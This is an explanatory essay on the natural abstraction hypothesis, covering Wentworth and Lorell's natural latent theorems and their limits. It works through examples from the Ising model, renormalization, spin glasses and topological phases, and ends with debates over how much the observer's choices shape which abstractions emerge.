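Wentworth and Lorell's later work needs no infinite chain. They introduced the main idea in *Natural Latents: The Math*, where they described the handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing. The fullest statement is by Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*. It concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. They assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe there, but may explain it with different latent variables, which are quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. A latent can have two properties:

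- *Mediation*: the parts are independent once the latent is known. Two batches of rolls of a loaded die are independent given the die's bias. The mediation error of a latent Λ is I[X₁;X₂|Λ], the information the parts still share when Λ is known.
- *Redundancy*: either part alone is enough to determine the latent, as any patch of a gear reveals its rotation speed. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing only one part, H[Λ|X₁] or H[Λ|X₂].

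A *natural latent* has both properties, exactly or approximately.

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose Λ mediates between the parts X₁ and X₂, meaning that they are independent given Λ, and R is redundant, meaning that it can be calculated from either part alone. The value of R calculated from X₁ always equals the value calculated from X₂. But given Λ, these two values are also independent, and independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. R therefore has only one possible value once Λ is known, which makes R a function of Λ.

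A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant variable, because it determines every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, so they can differ only in labelling, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses. A natural latent gives her this guarantee. No other latent would, because Bob might use X₁ itself as his latent. X₁ is a mediator, since someone who knows X₁ has nothing left to learn about it from X₂. Alice's latent would then have to be a function of X₁ and, by the same argument, of X₂, which is the redundancy condition. The guarantee runs in one direction only, since Bob's latent may contain a great deal that Alice's lacks. It also means only that a translation from Bob's latent to Alice's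 exists, which is not much help if nobody can compute it.

### Temperature and coins

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. The parts are chunks of gas that are much larger than a molecule and not too close together. A cubic millimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules. Someone who knew all their speeds could work out the temperature to within a few millionths of a degree, and would get almost the same answer from any other chunk. Temperature therefore meets the redundancy condition, and it meets the mediation condition because chaos scrambles the other details.

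Their worked numerical example uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is nearly redundant, because the two batches give different medians only if the bias is close to one half. Biases within about 0.03 of one half make up roughly 6 percent of the possible range, and there the median is uncertain by up to one bit. The exact calculation gives a redundancy error of 0.058 bits.

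The approximate form of the theorem bounds the uncertainty about the redundant variable, given the mediator, by the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. In this example, the bound is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The actual uncertainty about the median of a batch, for someone who knows the bias, is about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose by a factor of three. Still, it gives a definite limit for a finite number of flips, which the telephone theorem could not provide. For more than two parts, the proven bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into two large batches.

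The coin example illustrates the theorem but does not provide a natural latent. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median can account for at most one bit, so it is a poor mediator. The bias is a perfect mediator, but no finite number of flips determines it exactly.

The chain of bits contains a natural latent when the two parts are the starting shell and the shell 20 steps later, with the slow bit left out. The latent is the copied bit. Either shell reveals it, and given its value the two shells share only 0.0001 bits of information. Adjacent shells still share 0.53 bits given the same latent.

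Adding the slow bit back shows why scale separation matters. At 100 steps, a latent that omits the slow bit leaves 0.56 bits of shared information unexplained. A latent that includes the bit's original value has a redundancy error of 0.44 bits, because that value can no longer be reliably recovered from the later shell. At distances where each bit is either almost perfectly preserved or almost completely lost, one of these two latents has only a small error. Wentworth and Lorell give a general version as an example. If one component of a system almost certainly stays the same over some period and everything else is thoroughly scrambled, that component is approximately a natural latent between the system's states at the beginning and the end.

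### When is there a natural latent?

None of these theorems guarantees that a natural latent exists. Suppose two boxes of gas have exchanged heat until they reached the same temperature, while a third has always been insulated from them. Any variable that makes all three boxes independent must include the temperature of the first two. But the third box contains no information about that temperature, so the variable is not redundant across all three. The three boxes together therefore have no natural latent, although the first two do.

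An exact natural latent between two parts exists only if both parts contain some quantity without error and are otherwise independent. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) shows that a little noise is enough to violate this condition. If X₂ is a perfect copy of a random bit X₁, that bit is an exact natural latent. If there is a one percent chance that X₂ is instead a fresh random bit, the parts still share 0.955 bits of information, but no informative variable can be determined with certainty from each part alone. X₁ still works well as a latent, with an error of about 0.045 bits, so the approximate version of the theory tolerates this much noise.

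With more noise, the approximation gets worse. When the copy is wrong 10 percent of the time, as in a single step of the chain, the parts share 0.53 bits, but the simplest variable that fully explains the overlap carries 0.87. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) works out the trade-off between the two kinds of error for pairs of measurements with a joint bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. It uses a milder measure of redundancy error: how much the second measurement adds to what the first reveals about the latent. Even on this measure, as the measurements become nearly identical, no latent has both errors below about a fifth of a bit.

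The minimum error applies to temperature too. No chunk of gas determines every digit of the temperature, so the latent has to be a rounded temperature, and two chunks still share some information about the digits that rounding removed. But for an observer who starts out unsure of the temperature by about 10 degrees, two cubic-millimetre chunks share roughly 22 bits, and the minimum error of a fifth of a bit is only one percent of that. For two measurements with a correlation of 0.5, the same formula gives a minimum error of 0.085 bits out of 0.21 shared, or about 40 percent. Natural latents therefore describe quantities that many parts of a system record precisely well, but loose statistical associations poorly.

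The 2025 theorems use the strict form of redundancy, in which each part nearly determines the latent. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier worked with a weaker form, in which the latent may also contain randomness of its own. When they released *Natural Latents*, they believed they had proved that whenever a latent of the weaker kind exists, a strict one exists with comparable errors, but the proof had a fatal flaw. In 2026 Lorell used language models to produce a new, computer-checked proof for two parts, in which the total error grows by a factor of at most 1,771. Others have since reduced the factor to 96, and numerical searches suggest the true value is around 2. With a factor of 96, an error of a fifth of a bit could become 19 bits, so for now the guarantee is useful only when the initial errors are tiny.

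### What must the two agents already share?

The approximation terms in the 2025 paper cover imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not imperfect agreement between Alice and Bob, whose predictions about the two parts must be identical. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) had already shown that such disagreement matters. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are strings of a million bits. Alice is almost sure that the second string is a copy of the first, and Bob is almost sure that the strings are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion.

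Alice's and Bob's predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the measure Wentworth and Lorell use for their other errors. Yet Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit string, and Bob's is empty. Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit.

Commenters on the essay doubted that this was a defect. Alice and Bob hold radically different theories, even though 50 bits of evidence could convert either to the other's, and one would expect such a conversion to change their concepts. This defence of the definition is reasonable, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. A person and an AI system will never make identical predictions, so anyone translating between them needs to know how much they can disagree before the translation fails. Wentworth and Lorell partly addressed this with a way of constructing the latents that limits the effect of disagreement, but the bound weakens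 as the number of variables grows. In the discussion of *Natural Latents*, they acknowledged still having no general result for approximate agreement.

Alice and Bob must also divide the world into the same parts. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, but the theorems take the division as given. Other ways of describing the same system can have different natural latents or none.

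The theorems also don't show that minds will use natural latents where they exist. Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal reasons to expect that they will. A system that must pass its predictions through a narrow channel has an incentive to send the smallest mediator, and a system that must cope with losing any single input has an incentive to track what the inputs share. Both are claims about the pressures that shape a mind, and nobody has yet turned either into a theorem.

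Finally, uniqueness up to relabelling does not determine how shared information divides into separate concepts. If a gear's rotation speed and temperature together form a natural latent, then their sum and difference, in suitable units, count as the same latent. Chan and colleagues had found this limitation in the earlier results, and the theorems do not remove it.

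## Why are phase transitions the strongest case?

Relabelling does little harm when the distant parts of a system share only one bit of information. In an idealized magnet whose atoms point either up or down, that bit is the direction most of them point, and the only possible relabelling swaps the two names. Heating the magnet past a certain temperature removes the bit. Physicists call this kind of abrupt change in large-scale behaviour a phase transition.

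### The Ising model

The simplest model of such a magnet is the Ising model, which the physicist Ernst Ising analysed in the 1920s. In two dimensions it is a square grid with a spin at each site, either s = +1 (up) or s = −1 (down). Only nearest neighbours interact, and a pair has less energy when its spins agree. At equilibrium, the probability of a whole pattern of spins is

P(pattern) ∝ exp(K Σ sᵢsⱼ)

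where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. The coupling K is the strength of the interaction divided by kT, so a large K means a cold magnet. Two neighbours with no other contacts would agree e^(2K) times as often as they disagree, or 2.7 times as often at K = 0.5.

Nothing in this rule favours up over down, yet on a large, cold grid most spins across the whole grid point the same way. An *order parameter* is a macrovariable that is zero in one phase of matter and nonzero in another. For the Ising model it is the magnetization M, the average of all the spins. *Onsager and Kaufman's calculation of the spontaneous magnetization of the Ising model* (Baxter, 2011) defines M² as the correlation between two spins in the limit where they are infinitely far apart. A nonzero M therefore means that a spin carries some information about other spins at any distance.

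Lars Onsager wrote the exact formula for M on a conference blackboard in 1948, and C. N. Yang published the first derivation in 1952. For couplings above a critical value of ½ ln(1 + √2), or about 0.4407, it is

M = (1 − 1/sinh⁴ 2K)^(1/8)

and for weaker couplings M is zero. At K = 0.5 the formula gives M = 0.91, which means that about 96 percent of the spins point the same way. At K = 0.45 it gives 0.75. Even at K = 0.441, where the temperature is only 0.07 percent below critical, M is still 0.49. A slight further warming takes it to zero.

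This abruptness is the main reason the case looks objective. The length of the summary for the stirred air in a box depended on how far ahead the observer wanted to forecast, but no observer has to choose the temperature at which the magnetization appears.

The formula strictly holds only for an infinite grid, and Soares had objected that Wentworth's mathematics relied on treating finite collections as infinite. But a finite magnet comes very close to the ideal. To switch from mostly up to mostly down, a 100 × 100 grid at K = 0.5 whose edges wrap around must pass through patterns in which two walls between up and down regions stretch across the whole grid. Onsager's result for the free energy of such a wall implies that the grid is in one of these patterns less than one billionth of a billionth of the time.

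### A one-bit natural latent

Suppose an observer knows that K = 0.5 but doesn't know which direction most spins point, and can look at either of two large, widely separated blocks of spins. The majority direction is very nearly a natural latent, which is a variable that can be learned from either part alone and that makes the parts independent once it is known.

A single spin points in the winning direction 96 percent of the time, which leaves 0.26 bits of uncertainty. A majority vote among nine widely spaced spins is wrong only about once in 54,000 trials, and a block of several thousand spins makes the answer practically certain. Size is essential because, as a commenter on an essay by Wentworth and Lorell observed, no one can tell from a single atom that it belongs to a dog, and redundancy can hold only for much larger chunks.

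The winning direction also mediates the dependence between distant parts of the grid. Given that direction, the remaining correlation between two spins falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every 2.2 grid spacings between them, so blocks 50 spacings apart are practically independent. Without it, two distant single spins share 0.58 bits of information, and two distant large blocks share almost exactly one bit.

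Wilms, Troyer and Verstraete (2010), in *Mutual information in classical spin models*, found this bit numerically. They cut a long cylinder of spins in two and calculated how much information the halves share, for cylinders 32 and 64 spins around. Throughout the ordered phase, the halves of the wider cylinder shared one bit less than twice as much as those of the narrower one. The total must therefore have the form aL + 1, where L is the circumference. The first term comes from short-range correlations across the cut, and the extra bit comes from the direction most spins share. In the disordered phase, the total doubled with the circumference, so there was no extra bit.

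The total shared information was largest at about K = 0.41, in the disordered phase, not at the transition. Someone who looked for natural abstractions where shared information is greatest would therefore miss the transition. Most of that information comes from neighboring spins on either side of the cut, which is why a natural latent needs a gap between the blocks.

Above the critical temperature, correlations die out with distance. At K = 0.40 they fall by a factor of 2.7 every six spacings, and two blocks a few hundred spacings apart share essentially nothing. The natural latent is then empty. (An observer who didn't know the temperature could still estimate it from either block, so temperature would be a natural latent in both phases.)

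### What goes wrong at the critical point

At the critical coupling, the magnetization is zero but distant spins are still correlated. The correlation between two spins r spacings apart is about 0.70/r^(1/4), which is 0.22 at 100 spacings and 0.07 at 10,000. The grid contains patches of mostly-up and mostly-down spins of every size, so no scale is large enough to average them away.

Using larger blocks doesn't solve the problem at the critical point. If two square blocks are separated by a gap as wide as each block, the correlation between their magnetizations approaches 1 at K = 0.5 as the blocks grow, and 0 at K = 0.40. At the critical point it stays at about 0.7, whether the blocks are a hundred spins wide or a million. The blocks are then too strongly correlated for an empty latent to mediate between them, but too weakly for a common variable to be estimated accurately from either one.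 The same problem arose for bell-shaped measurements with a moderate correlation.

Chen (2026), in *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models*, notes that in any classical system at equilibrium with local interactions, the region between two distant parts is a mediator that accounts for all the correlation between them, even at a critical point. In the Ising model, a closed ring of spins around one block can serve as the mediator. But a ring around a block 1,000 spins wide contains about 4,000 spins, and nobody could work out their directions from the distant block. Step 1 of the physical argument therefore provides a mediator, but a small mediator requires something more, such as scale separation.

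A simpler version of the model, in which every spin interacts equally with every other, behaves similarly. According to *The classical mutual information in mean-field spin glass models* (2015), the information its two halves share stays finite at every temperature except the critical one, where it grows with the logarithm of the number of spins.

### Renormalization by hand

*Renormalization* is repeated coarse-graining and rescaling. At each step, physicists replace a grid of spins with a coarser one, calculate the coupling that makes the coarser grid behave the same way, and shrink it to the original spacing. Repeating these steps shows which microscopic details still matter at large scales.

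For the two-dimensional Ising model, the exact calculation is difficult because removing some spins creates new interactions among the rest, and the number of these interactions grows with every step. MIT's *The Niemeijer–van Leeuwen Cumulant Approximation* describes a shortcut that Alexander Migdal and Leo Kadanoff developed. The calculation keeps every second spin along each direction of the grid. It deletes the bonds that don't touch a retained spin and doubles the strength of the others from K to 2K to compensate. Each neighbouring pair of retained spins then has one removed spin between them, attached to both by these stronger bonds.

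If the two retained spins agree, the spin between them can agree with both or oppose both, and the two cases have a total weight of e^(4K) + e^(−4K) = 2 cosh 4K. If they disagree, it must side with one of them, and the total weight is 2. Agreement is therefore cosh 4K times as likely as disagreement. A direct bond of strength K′ would make it e^(2K′) times as likely, so the new coupling is

K′ = ½ ln cosh 4K

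Each step doubles the distance between neighbouring spins. Two magnets that start with almost the same coupling can end up very different:

| Steps | Original spacings between neighbours | Coupling, starting from 0.30 | Coupling, starting from 0.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.310 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.292 | 0.320 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.269 | 0.348 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.211 | 0.437 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.096 | 0.745 |
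| 10 | 1,024 | 0.005 | 1.943 |

After ten steps, neighbouring spins in the first magnet are almost independent, as they would be at a very high temperature. In the second, two neighbouring spins would agree about 49 times as often as they disagreed, even if no other spins influenced them. The coupling stays the same at every step if it starts at a fixed point between the two starting values, K = 0.305. This fixed point represents the critical magnet, which looks statistically the same at every scale.

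Near the fixed point, each step multiplies the coupling's distance from it by 1.68. This factor determines how the correlation length, the distance over which spins are strongly correlated, grows as the magnet approaches the critical temperature. If the coupling starts a small amount δ from the fixed point, it takes about ln(1/δ)/ln 1.68 steps to move well away. Each step doubles the scale, so the correlation length is proportional to 1/δ^ν, with ν = ln 2/ln 1.68 = 1.34. Numbers such as ν, which describe how quickly quantities grow or vanish near a phase transition, are called *critical exponents*.

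The shortcut shows how a smooth rule, applied repeatedly, can sort nearly identical magnets into two groups, but its numbers are wrong. The exact critical coupling is 0.4407, so real Ising grids with couplings of 0.30 and 0.31 would both be disordered. The exact value of ν is 1. SLAC's *The Migdal Recursion Formula* applies the same approximation with the operations in a different order, which moves the fixed point to 0.609 but leaves the factor at 1.68. With infinitely small changes of scale, the fixed point matches the exact value of 0.4407. Kawashima (2025), in *Simple Real-Space RG Transformations*, warns that the method generally gives the wrong exponents and that there is no obvious systematic way to improve it.

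### Relevant and irrelevant details

Physicists call a detail *relevant* if renormalization magnifies it and *irrelevant* if renormalization shrinks it. For the Ising model near its critical point, the two relevant quantities are the distance from the critical temperature and the strength of any outside magnetic field. Most other features of the material, such as a weak interaction between diagonal neighbours, change the critical temperature but are irrelevant to how the magnet behaves near it.

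In *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (2013), Machta, Chachra and colleagues simulated a 64 × 64 Ising grid at its critical point, with 13 parameters for an external field and the couplings between nearby spins. They calculated how well someone observing the spins could detect a small change in each combination of parameters. To coarsen the view, they hid half the spins in a checkerboard pattern, then half of the remainder, and so on, without changing the underlying model.

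When all the spins were visible, the temperature and field combinations were the easiest to detect, and the other eleven were about equally detectable. As more spins were hidden, the other eleven became steadily harder to detect, while those two barely changed. Machta and colleagues call combinations that strongly affect predictions "stiff" and those that hardly affect them "sloppy". In a seven-parameter model of diffusing particles, all seven parameters were equally easy to measure after one time step. After many steps, the spread of the particles depended almost entirely on their average drift, their diffusion constant and any change in their number.

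This is better evidence for step 3 of the physical argument than the telephone theorem, because someone has counted the quantities that survive here, while the telephone theorem puts no limit on how many do. But the short list still depends on the query. Machta and colleagues point out that an Ising model with only nearest-neighbour couplings describes even a ferromagnet poorly for an observer who can see every spin. They find similarly sloppy parameters in models from biology and elsewhere, but there they often cannot identify the separation of scales that explains the pattern in physics.

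These results also concern a different kind of compression from natural latents. *Invariance before structure* (2026) distinguishes compression of a system's states from compression of its parameters. The winning direction summarizes the state of one magnet, while the stiff parameters summarize what kind of magnet it is. A mind could need one summary without needing the other.

Irrelevance also explains why very different materials behave alike near their critical points, which physicists call *universality*. The Ising model becomes a crude model of a fluid if an up spin represents a small cell of space that contains a molecule and a down spin represents an empty cell. The order parameter is then the difference in density between liquid and vapour. Machta and colleagues note that near the critical point the model correctly describes the pattern of fluctuations in magnets, in the density of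 fluids, and in pairs of liquids that are about to separate. Quanta Magazine reports that many unrelated substances share the same critical exponents, and that Kenneth Wilson worked out the mathematical explanation in 1971.

Some details do matter, including the number of dimensions and the directions in which atoms can point. In a two-dimensional grid, the magnetization vanishes as the one-eighth power of the distance from the critical temperature. In three dimensions, the exponent is about 0.33, both for the density difference in fluids and for magnets whose atoms favour a single axis. Magnets whose atoms can point in any direction have a slightly different exponent.

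Universality shows that large-scale behaviour can be independent of what a thing is made of, as the natural abstraction hypothesis requires, but it doesn't show that minds will share everyday concepts. Water and iron share critical exponents only near their critical points, and the details that don't affect those exponents include everything that distinguishes the two substances. A mind that kept only what universality preserves would have a concept of "Ising-like transition" but no concept of water or iron. Physicists arrived at the concept of such a transition only in the twentieth century, long after people had words for both substances.

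The abruptness of phase transitions supports everyday words such as "liquid" and "gas" more than shared exponents do. At ordinary pressures, boiling changes the density of water more than a thousandfold, so any observer would notice two kinds of stuff. But the sharp boundary between liquid and gas ends at water's critical point, at about 374 °C and 218 times atmospheric pressure. One can turn liquid water into vapour without any boiling by raising the pressure, heating the water past that point and then lowering the pressure again.

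### Keeping what matters far away

Renormalization usually starts with a physicist choosing how to coarse-grain a system, for instance by replacing each 2 × 2 block with its majority value. If abstractions are features of the world, the system should determine that choice. Wentworth proposes keeping whatever information is relevant far away, and physicists had already built an algorithm on nearly the same idea.

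Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, divide a system into a small region, a buffer around it and the distant environment. They look for the summary of the small region, at a given size, that shares the most information with the environment. The buffer keeps short-range correlations from dominating the summary. They search with a neural network that is given only sample patterns of spins, with no information about energy or magnetization.

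When trained to summarize a 2 × 2 block of Ising spins in one bit, the network gave all four spins equal weight. This amounts to summarizing the block by its magnetization, as Kadanoff had proposed on physical grounds. Koch-Janusz and Ringel then applied the procedure up to four times to 128 × 128 grids. The results located the critical temperature to within 1 percent and gave ν = 1.0 ± 0.15, compared with the exact value of 1.

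Koch-Janusz and Ringel's other example, the dimer model, is more impressive because the magnetization of a block of spins is an obvious thing to try. In the dimer model, dominoes cover a grid so that every site belongs to exactly one domino. Over long distances, the arrangement behaves like a fluctuating electric field, but a mathematician has to transform the problem to see this. The network found the field's components from samples alone. Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of strongly linked spins that formed a conspicuous local pattern but had no effect on anything distant, and the network filtered them out. *Emergence* (2025), a review, calls the dimer model a stringent test because its large-scale variables are so different from the dominoes.

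A standard network trained on the same dimer model, but only to reproduce the patterns within the small region, learned different features that were useless for renormalization. The electric field emerged only when a network had to keep information relevant to distant regions, so shared concepts depend on minds sharing that need (step 4 of the argument).

Gordon, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory*, explained why the method works. They score a summary by multiplying the number of bits it provides about the environment by β, then subtracting the number of bits it keeps about the small region. When β is small, the best summary is empty. Once β passes a threshold, the best summary keeps one feature. Gordon and colleagues proved that for a critical system on a cylinder with a wide buffer, this feature is the most relevant quantity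 in the sense of renormalization. For the Ising model, it is the magnetization.

Their threshold is approximately

β = exp(4πΔ · b/L)

where b is the width of the buffer, L is the circumference of the cylinder, and Δ is a number that measures how quickly correlations in the feature fade. For magnetization Δ is 1/8, and for the local energy, the next most persistent quantity, it is 1. With a buffer as wide as the circumference, the threshold for magnetization is about 4.8. Over the same gap, the signal from the local energy is roughly 60,000 times weaker. The gap between the two exponents therefore does some of the work that scale separation does in a gas.

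This result identifies the quantity that survives, which the telephone theorem cannot do. It also shows that a summary can be objectively the best available without making the rest of the system independent. At the critical point, distant blocks have no accurate natural latent, but the physics still determines which single feature of a block is most worth keeping.

The theorem covers uniform systems with short-range interactions. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) likewise describes the method as well suited to homogeneous spatial systems, and mentions a related approach for systems that change over time, which looks for features with long-lasting correlations. Gordon and colleagues also say that what counts as relevant always depends on a task. Their task is to predict the distant environment, and the system determines that task once somebody has chosen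 the region and the buffer.

Physicists have continued to develop the method. *Improving CFT Operators Using Machine Learning* (2026) applies it to three models at their critical points, where it helps construct the quantities used in theories of critical behaviour. The network uses a disc of spins and a thin ring some distance away. But the researchers also specify how its output must behave under the model's symmetries, so not everything the network finds comes from the samples alone.

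*Informational and algebraic renormalization group* (Mori and Nagasawa, 2026) extends renormalization to general quantum systems, including small ones. It treats each step as a noisy communication channel and defines a measure of the microscopic information lost to coarse-graining, which grows as the steps accumulate.

Chen examines coarse-graining steps that preserve all the information a block shares with its surroundings. Such a step discards only information private to the block, so a local procedure can reconstruct the original probabilities from the coarse version. Renormalization and mediation can disagree even for these steps, which seem much like natural abstractions. In a model Chen constructs, the steps lead to a state of complete randomness, which would suggest that nothing matters at large scales. In the original system, however, the region between two parts does not account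 for all of their correlation, no matter how wide that region is. The model has long-range interactions, so it lies outside step 1 of the argument, but it still shows that passing the renormalization test does not prove that a system has the structure Wentworth and Lorell's theorems require.

### Spin glasses and topological phases

Some phases of matter have no order parameter as simple as magnetization. In a spin glass, such as copper with a small percentage of manganese atoms scattered through it, some pairs of spins have lower energy when aligned and others when opposed, so no arrangement minimizes the energy of every pair. At low temperatures, each spin freezes in a particular direction, but the pattern looks random and the magnetization is zero.

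Physicists can detect the frozen order by comparing two copies of a glass with identical interactions. The *overlap* is the product of the two copies' spins at each site, averaged over all sites. Two large Ising magnets at K = 0.5 have an overlap of either +0.83 or −0.83. Giorgio Parisi showed that in a spin glass where every spin interacts with every other, the overlap can take a whole range of values, and that describing the phase requires a function instead of a number. Physicists have long disagreed about whether ordinary three-dimensional glasses behave the same way. Disordered systems are among the systems Gordon and colleagues hope to apply their method to next.

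Daniel Mattis introduced a simpler disordered magnet that shows why disorder matters to an observer. It is an Ising magnet with the meaning of up and down reversed at a random half of its sites and the interactions adjusted to match. The new magnet has the same energies and critical temperature as the original, and below that temperature it still has one bit of large-scale order. An observer with a list of the reversed sites can read that bit from any large block, but the list itself requires one bit for every site. Without the list, the spins in distant blocks look unrelated.

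Topological phases go further, because no local measurement reveals their order. The best-known example is Alexei Kitaev's toric code, a quantum model of spins on a grid that covers the surface of a doughnut. It has four states of lowest energy, and no small patch contains any information about which one the system is in. The redundancy condition therefore fails completely for small patches, however many there are.

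But for a suitable choice of the four states, a measurement along a closed band around the doughnut does distinguish them. A second band around it in the same direction gives the same result. The information is therefore redundant between bands but absent from patches, so whether the toric code has an informative natural latent depends on how one divides up the surface.

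## What does the observer still choose?

Other systems besides the toric code have natural latents that depend on how one divides them up. Anyone who looks for a natural abstraction has to decide how to divide a system into parts, what counts as far away, and what to predict. If two minds can reasonably decide differently, they may end up with different summaries of the system even if they agree about all its physics.

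### Dividing a system into parts

Chan and colleagues object that a change of coordinates can remove redundancy from a system. Suppose two particles of equal mass lie on a line. Their positions X₁ and X₂ jointly follow a bell-shaped distribution, with equal spreads and a correlation of 0.9. The information they share is

I[X₁;X₂] = −½ log₂(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 1.2 bits

so anyone who finds one particle has a good idea where the other is. But a physicist could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass, (X₁ + X₂)/2, and its separation, X₂ − X₁. The covariance of these two quantities is proportional to the variance of X₂ minus the variance of X₁, which is zero. For a joint bell-shaped distribution, zero covariance means independence, so the centre of mass and the separation share no information at all.

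The same trick can create redundancy. If two unrelated quantities have bell-shaped distributions and one has 19 times the variance of the other, their sum and difference have a correlation of 0.9.

In his 2023 reply to Chan and colleagues, Wentworth argued that locality strongly favours one way of dividing up the world. Things interact with their neighbours, so the parts should be patches of space. A variable that mixes the states of five widely separated patches makes little sense, and an agent's senses will not normally pick up such mixtures. People can still describe each patch however they like, but this freedom is harmless. The two particles share 1.2 bits whether an observer records X₁ in centimetres or inches.

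Erik Jenner, one of Chan's co-authors, was tentatively sceptical. He thought it perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, which mixes every particle with every other. He also doubted that one could separate local changes of variables from the rest. Someone could mix particle 1 with particle 2, then 2 with 3, then 3 with 4. Each step involves only neighbours, but the final variable depends on all four particles. Physicists often use such variables to describe a crystal's vibrations, as a set of waves that each span the whole crystal.

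The physicist Jess Riedel commented that a similar problem arises in quantum mechanics. He tries to identify the variables that behave classically by looking for information that many separate systems record, and the result depends on how one divides the world into systems. He and several other researchers also rely on locality, which he considers about as fundamental as any constraint in physics. They use what is essentially Wentworth's rule, requiring a definition to give the same answer whatever happens within each patch of space but allowing the answer to change if someone mixes the patches together.

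Locality answers Jenner's example better than it first appears to. Suppose a pebble isn't rotating and its position is uncertain by about a centimetre. Its atoms vibrate by roughly 10⁻¹¹ metres, so two distant atoms share about 29 bits of information about their positions along each axis. Switching to centre-of-mass coordinates removes this redundancy, but only because the physicist has found the quantity all the atoms share and made it a coordinate. The pebble's position is an obvious abstraction in both descriptions.

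But locality doesn't determine the size or shape of the patches, and the Ising model and the toric code show that both can matter.

### Deciding what is far away

Chan and colleagues point out that the summary in the telephone theorem depends on which nested boundaries one draws. For example, each cell in a square grid could hold two bits, the first copied from the cell on its left and the second from the cell below. At the left and bottom edges, coin tosses set the bits that have no neighbour to copy from.

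Now consider what distant cells reveal about the cell in the bottom left corner:

| Boundaries | What survives about the corner cell |
|---|---|
| Successive columns, moving right | Its first bit |
| Successive rows, moving up | Its second bit |
| The outer edges of larger and larger squares around the corner | Both bits |

The rules of the grid are the same in all three cases. Real boundaries also differ in when they begin and end. Someone watching a firework from a kilometre away observes a pattern of colours followed by a bang, while someone who samples the air downwind an hour later detects a little smoke and some metal salts.

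Wentworth's later definition of redundancy uses a process called resampling instead of boundaries. One picks a variable at random, erases its value, and draws a new value from its probabilities given all the other variables. After many repetitions, anything one can still learn about the original state must have been present in more than one place. In the grid, the rest of a cell's row determines its first bit and the rest of its column determines its second, so resampling preserves both bits of the corner cell. Chan and colleagues sketch an argument that any summary obtained from boundaries is a function of the information that survives resampling, but they had not fully proved it.

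To resample a system, the observer still needs a list of variables, which brings back the problem of how to divide the system up. The observer must also decide how many copies of a piece of information are enough. Redrawing one variable at a time is too permissive because it preserves anything stored in just two places, so in practice the observer would redraw several at once. But redrawing an entire row of the grid together would destroy the bit its cells share. In a small system, the number of variables redrawn together can determine which abstractions survive.

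### Predicting one molecule

In a published conversation with Wentworth, Martín Soto, who also works on AI alignment, suggested that pressure is a useful abstraction because people care about large-scale patterns, and that someone who cared only about the position of one molecule would have no use for it. Wentworth replied that pressure, volume and temperature would still be a good summary for that person, because they contain nearly everything an observer can use to predict the later state of the gas, which includes the molecule's position. Soto objected that knowing the pressure does not help anyone find the molecule.

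Both are right, because a summary can be sufficient for a query and still contain things the query doesn't need. Suppose an observer wants to know which cubic centimetre of a 10-centimetre box will contain the molecule. The 1,000 possible answers are equally likely whatever the pressure is, so the observer has about 10 bits of uncertainty. The smallest summary that serves this query is the shape of the box. Wentworth mentioned an extreme case, in which someone who wants the tenth most significant bit of the molecule's position can only guess, and so needs no summary.

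His main answer was that observers don't choose their macrostates freely. Their senses and instruments determine which states they can tell apart, and after that they can only discard more information. Soto concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that natural abstractions depend on the observer, because someone with different senses might be left with a different summary.

What belongs in a summary still depends on what the observer can measure. Suppose an observer could locate one marked molecule in the box to within a centimetre. Chaos makes the molecule's exact path unpredictable within about a nanosecond, but the molecule wanders away from its starting point only gradually. In ordinary air, the observer's advantage in guessing which half of the box contains it has a decay time of about 50 seconds. The starting position therefore belongs in this observer's summary for most of a minute, but an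 observer with only a thermometer and a pressure gauge would not need it.

### Does general intelligence restore agreement?

In the pixel game from *Abstractions are not Natural*, a difference in goals has the same effect as a difference in instruments. One agent divides the 6 × 6 board into top and bottom halves, and the other divides it into rim and centre. These divisions are as unrelated as pressure and the position of one molecule. Each half contains 10 rim pixels and 8 central ones, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim.

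Wentworth had replied that capable, general-purpose minds should converge anyway, and he explained why in the conversation with Soto. If players discover how to win a game only late in the play, until then they do best to gather resources, information and tools that would help with many possible goals, so they have reason to track many of the same things. He thinks humans have this kind of general intelligence, and expects the AI systems that matter most to have it too. Even if an AI developed a goal about some pattern of molecules, people could probably learn the concept once they paid attention to it. Soto found this reasonable but wanted a more quantitative argument.

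The pixel game shows what the reply leaves out. If the players didn't know the scoring rule in advance, neither could rely on halves or rims. There are 2³⁶ possible target patterns, about 69 billion, and only the complete board serves all of them. Preparing for many goals therefore pushes an agent to keep more detail. In a gas, an agent preparing for many goals can keep a short summary, because most of the detail soon becomes useless for every goal. General intelligence can make up for different goals only where the physics has already removed most of the detail those goals might have required.

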